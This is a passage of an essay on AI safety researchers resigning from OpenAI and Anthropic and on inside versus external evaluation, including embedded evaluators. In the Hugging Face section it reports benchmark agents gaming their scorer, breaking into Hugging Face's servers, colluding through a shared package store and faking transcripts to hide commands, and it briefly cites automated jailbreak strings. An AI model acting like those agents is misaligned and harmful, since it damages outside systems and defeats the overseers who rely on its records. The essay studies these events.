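People who resign can speak more freely, although confidentiality agreements still restrict what they may disclose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was considered fit to publish. That August, he and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote that OpenAI's complaints about a Californian AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith". They would probably not have published that while OpenAI employed them.

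Some people leave because they no longer want to contribute. Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, said he did not want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). This reason is strongest for people in capabilities work, because they withdraw labour they think is harmful. A safety researcher who leaves also withdraws labour she presumably thinks is useful.

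Outsiders can also learn from a resignation, because they can see who leaves a company but not how it divides its computing power. After Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in 2024, an essay in Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The quiet resignations that Shlegeris describes also remove a critic from the company, but they give the public much less information and no reason to ask why the person left.

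### OpenAI after the departures of 2024

Four months after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo told Goldman that he estimated about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He said nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

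OpenAI did not replace the Superalignment team with a similar one that year, though some of the team's researchers could continue similar projects in other teams. The company created its Safety and Security Committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI security, to its board in August. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), OpenAI also formed a Mission Alignment team, which it dissolved after 16 months and absorbed into other groups.

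According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI had around 200 full-time safety staff by 2026, more than half of the roughly 373 that Olson counted at four leading companies. The large increase over Kokotajlo's count doesn't necessarily show a recovery, because he counted only people working on future AGI, while Olson's total also seems to include staff who deal with present products. Nobody has published a figure showing whether the group Kokotajlo described ever regained its size.

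Hirschman's model would predict that OpenAI's safety staff lost influence because the most outspoken of them left. Kokotajlo thinks the loss began earlier, with safety staff becoming increasingly marginal after three directors concerned with AGI safety lost their board seats in November 2023. If he is right, people left partly because their arguments had already stopped working, and the safety staff had less influence left to lose. The loss was not permanent, since the company's own researchers raised the concerns that preceded the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

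Many of those who left also continued to work on AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that Leike and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and that Sutskever founded a company to develop safe superintelligence.

The clearest result of the resignations was that OpenAI dropped the exit terms Kokotajlo had refused, which made it easier for employees who left later to speak out. The resignations did not get the Californian bill into law, because the governor vetoed it that September.

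### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had spent three years on pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”*. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts on X, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", reached more than 100 million people overnight.

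Hirschman's warning about losing the best critics hardly applied here. Coxon worked on making models more capable and had only just arrived, so Anthropic did not lose an established voice for safety. Two people who stayed also became more outspoken. Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead, shared Coxon's fear and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that earlier resignations had not drawn this kind of support from key staff. That support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee with a grudge.

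Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. But Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying, and the House had only four more working days before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that extreme predictions usually damaged their makers' credibility.

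The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which it says a decade of hearings had failed to do. That is the newspaper's judgement, and the senators had other reasons to act, including the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter on pacing. Two days before Coxon's post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. Because of these other events, it is also unclear whether the resignation hastened Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, which appeared four days later.

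His effect on public attention is easier to see. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's City Council, asked him to testify on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. That figure combines fear of AI with complaints about data centres, so it is weak evidence of Coxon's influence. By 1 December the Democrats, who had won both chambers, had still not agreed on a special committee, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

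Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists a new Claude and two new GPT models in the weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. Coxon had acknowledged that his resignation alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. On the day of the listing he joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters and told the news agency AFP that slowing the companies down was "a political problem now, not a technical problem".

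The same interview, published in The Standard as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), reports that Coxon had given up his unvested Anthropic shares, which made his warning more believable because it had cost him money. But he still held shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November he called them "blood money" and explained that he liked money. People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

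### David Robinson

Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, about a month after Coxon's from Anthropic, fits Hirschman's warning much better. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. *The Atlantic* published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October.

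Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. A company whose chatbot gives rude answers can apologise, fix the fault and learn from it, but it may not get a second chance after an AI agent does irreversible damage. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one mistake could not cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

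Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes two changes that Robinson proposed. AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. OpenAI could begin the first by hiring people, but the second, taken literally, would stop it from building such systems until the science existed. Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that some faults appear only when many people use a system, and that aviation also learned from its crashes. But Robinson worries that AI failures will do more harm than a single plane crash.

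Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's explanation for leaving. "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought", he wrote, but he and his colleagues were so busy with launches that they seldom had time even to consider big changes. This lack of time had limited him more than any lack of permission to speak. He concluded that much of the remedy was stronger outside incentives for safety.

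OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with external evaluators, improving its monitoring and holding models back when necessary. It had promised or begun most of this before Robinson left, so he can claim little credit for it. OpenAI lost an experienced writer of its safety reports, and the public gained a detailed criticism from someone who knew how the company prepared for launches. The essay attracted much less political attention than Coxon's posts. Robinson admitted that resignations like his had become "something of a cliché", and each new one probably surprises readers less than the last.

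### Conditions for resigning

Kokotajlo had thought about leaving OpenAI before the board crisis of November 2023 but stayed until April 2024. He told Goldman that he had probably done some good there and did not regret joining, but regretted not leaving sooner. An employee can try to avoid this regret by deciding in advance what would make her resign.

A useful condition specifies an event that someone else could confirm, a date by which the employee will check for it, and what she will do if it has happened. The table gives some invented examples.

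| Vague condition | Weakness | Version that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| "If the company becomes reckless" | Her idea of recklessness may change while she works there | "If it releases a model against the written advice of its safety committee" |
| "If it breaks its safety framework" | The company can rewrite the framework first | "If it releases a model without the safeguards that the framework required on 1 December 2026" |
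| "If my team loses its influence" | Influence fades gradually | "If my team gets less than 5% of research computing for two quarters in a row" |

The problem in the second row arose in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone who had resolved in 2023 to leave if the company broke the policy would have had no clear reason to go, because it had changed the rule instead of breaking it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, included this change in a list of criticisms of the company. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices it had made for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos. An employee with a vague condition for leaving could use Amodei's list to persuade herself that the company had kept the spirit of its promise. With a dated copy of the policy, she would at least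 have to admit that the event she had named had occurred.

People change their conditions for resigning because the company seldom crosses a line all at once. It may shorten one test to meet a deadline and then treat the shorter test as normal. By then the employee has more unvested shares, closer friends at work and perhaps a promotion that seems to give her more influence. Kokotajlo said that the majority's opinions and the staff's incentives at an AI company shape which views seem reasonable. Shaya Zarkesh noticed this effect in himself only after leaving Anthropic.

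Sometimes she should change the condition, for instance if the safety committee was wrong or the company has replaced a safeguard with a better one. She can write down beforehand what evidence would justify staying, and give the note to a friend who does not work in AI. If she later wants to make an exception, she has to explain it to that friend, who has nothing to gain from her decision.

She could also publish the condition. The blogger Lovkush suggested this to a capabilities researcher from Anthropic at a party. The researcher objected that staff would copy a standard statement with no consequences. Lovkush then proposed that employees declare every six months that they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave, and later suggested a private conversation at the same interval. The researcher seemed to accept that such a conversation would be useful, though Lovkush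 admits to a shaky memory of the exchange.

A public pledge to resign if a particular event happens makes it embarrassing to stay afterwards, so executives have more reason to believe the threat. In the example of the ten researchers, it might raise the executives' estimate of the chance of resignation from 20% towards 90%. But it also shows them exactly how far they can go without losing anyone. And outsiders can enforce a pledge only if they can see whether the event has happened. They can't if it concerns computing budgets or a confidential test, and an employee who explains her resignation may disclose a secret. She should therefore make a public pledge about an event that would appear in the company's published reports, and keep her other conditions for resigning on a private list.

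### People who are easy to replace

One objection is that companies fear losing only people they cannot easily replace. The example assumed that replacing each researcher would cost $5 million. If replacing an ordinary engineer costs $200,000, it would take more than 220 engineers, each 90% likely to leave, to make it worthwhile for the company to grant the month's delay. One person whose loss would cost $50 million could be enough alone, which is why Alex Turner tried to win over Jeff Dean at Google instead of starting with a mass petition.

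The objection is right about individual threats, but employees can also threaten to leave together. Most of OpenAI's staff did this in 2023 and got Sam Altman reinstated as CEO, although few of them were irreplaceable. However, they had job offers from Microsoft and the support of investors, and employees asking for a costly delay would usually have neither.

The cost of replacing an employee matters less when they resign publicly. Anthropic could presumably find another pretraining researcher, yet Coxon's departure caused it more public trouble than losing many senior people would have. Executives cannot know beforehand which resignations will attract that much attention. If one in 100 does a company $1 billion of damage, the average loss is $10 million, far more than it costs to hire a new engineer. However, any given resignation is unlikely to have this effect. Sofia Liguori's resignation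 from Google DeepMind over military contracts made the news but did not end the contracts.

The objection also affects how much is lost when someone resigns. An employee who is easy to replace has little leverage, but her resignation does little harm to safety at the company if her successor would do the job as carefully. The only researcher who can run an important test can make a serious threat to resign, but carrying it out might leave nobody to run the test. She has the most reason to make the threat early and over one specific decision, while the company can still keep her by changing that decision.

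## Inside work compared with external research

Someone who resigns from an AI company, or decides not to join one, can still study its models from outside. She could work for a university, a government institute, a campaign group or an external evaluator such as METR. The table compares the usual position of each of these with that of a company employee.

| | Employee | External evaluator | University researcher | Government institute | Campaign group |
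|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and internal records | Unreleased models, and the records the job requires | Whatever the contract allows | Released models and ones anyone can download | Some unreleased models and non-public tools | Public documents and leaks |
| Freedom to publish | Needs the employer's approval | Varies; the company can often remove confidential material | Nearly complete | Limited by agreements with companies and by secrecy rules | Nearly complete |
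| Choice of questions | Mostly the manager's | Negotiated with the company | The researcher's own, if somebody funds them | The government's | The group's own, if donors agree |
| Power to put a safeguard in place | Can build one, if managers allow it | Can only recommend one | Can invent one for others to use | Can recommend one, and advise on laws | Can press for laws or lawsuits |
| Dependence on company goodwill | High, for pay and promotion | High, for access | Low, unless the company funds the work | Moderate where testing is voluntary | Very low |

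University researchers can follow an idea without asking a company first. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues searched automatically for strings of text that would make a chatbot answer dangerous requests. They developed the strings on models anyone could download, then found that many also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial products, which only the companies could fix.

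Government institutes see more, but usually only with the companies' agreement. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the American institute arranged in 2024 to receive major new models from both companies before release. By 2025, the British institute was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, using tools the public did not have, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). These arrangements were voluntary, so a company might withhold its next model from an institute that had embarrassed it.

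An external evaluator can have good access and still lack the freedom to publish. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the model's raw written reasoning and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

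METR again had to negotiate over access and publication when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe the work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to break in through that weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible.

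OpenAI at first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, at the end of July. They had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out gaps in this material, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw written reasoning. They also had a copy of the agents' message board, from which they reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files.

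To find out how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An outsider who accepted a company's selection could not have reached this conclusion.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but their written reasoning suggests they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for using the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never switched on a transcript check, so the flags the agents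 already had would probably have passed.

The agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. Every case they noticed was a small test, but they could not rule out that they had missed more skilful tampering.

Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers, but without access to their reasoning it would have struggled to tell whether they were trying to steal answers or to understand a scorer. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

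### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned fixes would work. In July, METR had recommended a study of the behaviour's causes and thought a full study could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

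They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to request data, which meant knowing what to ask for.

The three investigators also had far too much text to read in six days, so they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents analyse it. The agents made mistakes, which the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later described the results as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent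 it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private version, but OpenAI allowed at most 30 in the public one. They paraphrased others, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they noted it in the report.

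Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, took up some of the questions METR had agreed to leave out. It asked whether OpenAI had kept safety promises it made to state attorneys general when it restructured, including in its decisions about how to supervise the models and when to resume training. The group did not need permission to ask this, but it had to rely on public information. OpenAI's staff had much of the missing evidence but were much less free to publish their conclusions.

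### Why the investigators needed employees

Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, was METR's technical contact. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the transcripts and what they thought the agents had been doing. One employee helped them examine another 18.8 million entries in the store of software packages, to check that these were not also messages. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, which let the investigators test their method for reconstructing the rest of the timeline.

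Employees knew things that the investigators could not learn from the files. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they so readily took orders from one another. The investigators could report this possible cause but not examine it, because training was outside their scope. An employee with access to the training records could have examined it, but would have needed the company's permission to make the findings public.

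OpenAI also depended on METR. It drew on METR's findings in its own report, which readers had more reason to believe because outsiders had examined much of the same evidence. Korbak and colleagues count the investigation among their proudest achievements. They write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" but rely on outside experts to work out what to do about them. Cotra was also free to call the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a personal opinion that an OpenAI employee would have found much harder to publish.

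METR could not install the wider monitoring that followed. Only OpenAI's staff could, and they had to do so in systems the investigators had never been allowed to search. People who are good at building safeguards therefore have a stronger reason to work inside than people who are mainly good at finding and explaining faults.

### How employment shapes what researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss and colleagues compared the published work of five AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with that of six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear once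 people use a product, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues also found little research on misinformation, addictive features and the use of AI in medicine and finance.

Companies are better placed than universities to study alignment before release, so part of this pattern may be a sensible division of labour. Someone worried about loss of control might even welcome it. But companies hold most of the data on how people use their products, so outsiders cannot easily do the research that companies neglect. The count covers only published papers, so it can't show whether company researchers ignored these problems or studied them and kept the results private.

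There is some evidence that AI companies keep research results private. The *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. Researchers said it was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini model look worse than theirs, and one said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security flaws, but required researchers to give the affected company time to fix the flaws before publishing.

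Delaying a safety paper by six months could make its result useless to a rival that releases a new model in the meantime. The delay could also protect the public if the paper explains how to defeat a safeguard. Outsiders who have never seen the paper cannot tell whether the company delayed it to withhold the result from rivals or to protect the public.

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in September 2025. In December, *Wired* reported that he had found it increasingly difficult to publish good research at OpenAI. In a farewell message, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Other people told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research under a new chief economist. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company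 should discuss hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was putting AI into the world.

Leaving OpenAI made it harder for Cunningham to do research using records of users' conversations, which outsiders could study only with the company's cooperation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which he co-wrote while at OpenAI, drew on such records. His case is weak evidence of how freely OpenAI's safety researchers could publish, because it concerns economics and is one person's judgement of one team.

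### The promise of embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders with access only to the model cannot inspect. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument about timing.

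When Amodei and Altman promised in September to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for such work also included a request for time to fix problems before publication.

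The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. As late as 5 October, both companies sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports.

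Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

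Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the tier above will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

### OpenAI's narrower contracts

OpenAI's terms with Apollo are among the more generous of the four agreements it signed in November. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will assess the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. They can study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but cannot publish results about it. They will give the unredacted report to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

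METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can choose its priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and notes that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

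That last task would need conversations with staff more than experiments on models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything substantial. Employees who fear retaliation would be unlikely to contact Apollo under that rule.

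OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that the company expected to deepen the arrangements. The first results should show how much these limits matter. Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls its right to explain such limitations essential.

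### Whether continuing access threatens independence

An evaluator who works inside a company gets to know the people being judged and wants to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from admitting investigators after future incidents. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

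The pressure can affect an evaluator who cares only about safety. Suppose she expects to get two serious faults fixed each year for the next five years, ten in all, and has just found another. If she publishes a blunt report, the company will fix the new fault but there is a 20% chance that it will end her access, which would cost her two future repairs on average. If she softens the report, the chance of a repair falls to 50%, so she loses only half a repair. She softens it, although nobody has threatened her. If a law guaranteed her access, the blunt report would cost her nothing. (The numbers are invented, and leave out what the public loses by reading the softer version.)

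Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But a bank can't choose its inspectors or refuse to have them back. Even that may not be enough to keep inspectors independent. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs as an inspector, said the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling whose account was right. An internal review led by the finance professor David Beim had warned the New York Fed in 2009 that its supervisors deferred too much to banks.

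Money and jobs can make evaluators more dependent on a company than access does. Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI except computing power, equipment and workspace. Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at the company. Mikita Balesni, for example, moved from Apollo to OpenAI. Such a move can bring useful knowledge into the company, but it can also make his former colleagues think about their own prospects.

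Despite these problems, embedding is no worse than testing from outside. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside OpenAI, it also needed the company's approval, and it saw much less. Anthropic's terms are better because METR can publish an unwelcome finding without permission, but Anthropic can still decline to renew them.

### Outside scrutiny of military AI

A tester or legal reviewer inside a defence organisation may know exactly how often a system fails but be forbidden to tell anyone without clearance. Most outside bodies are free to publish what they know but don't have access to that failure rate.

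Audit offices are a partial exception. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, has a legal right to most government records and employs people with security clearances. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on tests the Pentagon conducted between 2012 and 2017. The testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some programme officials dismissed such results as unrealistic. The GAO told Congress and the public about the pattern, but secrecy prevented it from naming the weapons in public.

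That report concerned ordinary software, but an audit of AI weapons could divide the work in the same way. Pentagon testers produce the evidence, and auditors who do not answer to the programme's managers bring it to Congress. The GAO can only recommend changes. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and the Pentagon agreed to write some. Auditors also need test results, so the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office weaken outside scrutiny as well as internal advocacy.

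Think tanks usually don't see classified results, but they can explain public rules that insiders misunderstand, as CSIS did with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Former officials such as Paul Scharre, who joined the think tank CNAS after leading the group that drafted the directive, know how the department makes decisions. Even years after leaving, they must submit for security review any writing that draws on their classified work. Some think tanks also take money from the Pentagon or arms manufacturers, so they have a reason to be cautious, like an evaluator who wants to keep her access.

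The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a special role under the Geneva Conventions and talks confidentially with armed forces about how they fight. In 2021 it asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. A serving officer could hardly campaign in public for such a treaty. The ICRC can argue without secret test results that a machine should never choose a person to kill, but it would need those results to show that a particular weapon is unpredictable. An internal tester is much better placed to show that.

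Outsiders sometimes get such details from insiders who take a serious risk. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds checking a target, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Settling the dispute would require the army's records of how long its officers spent on those checks and which targets they rejected.
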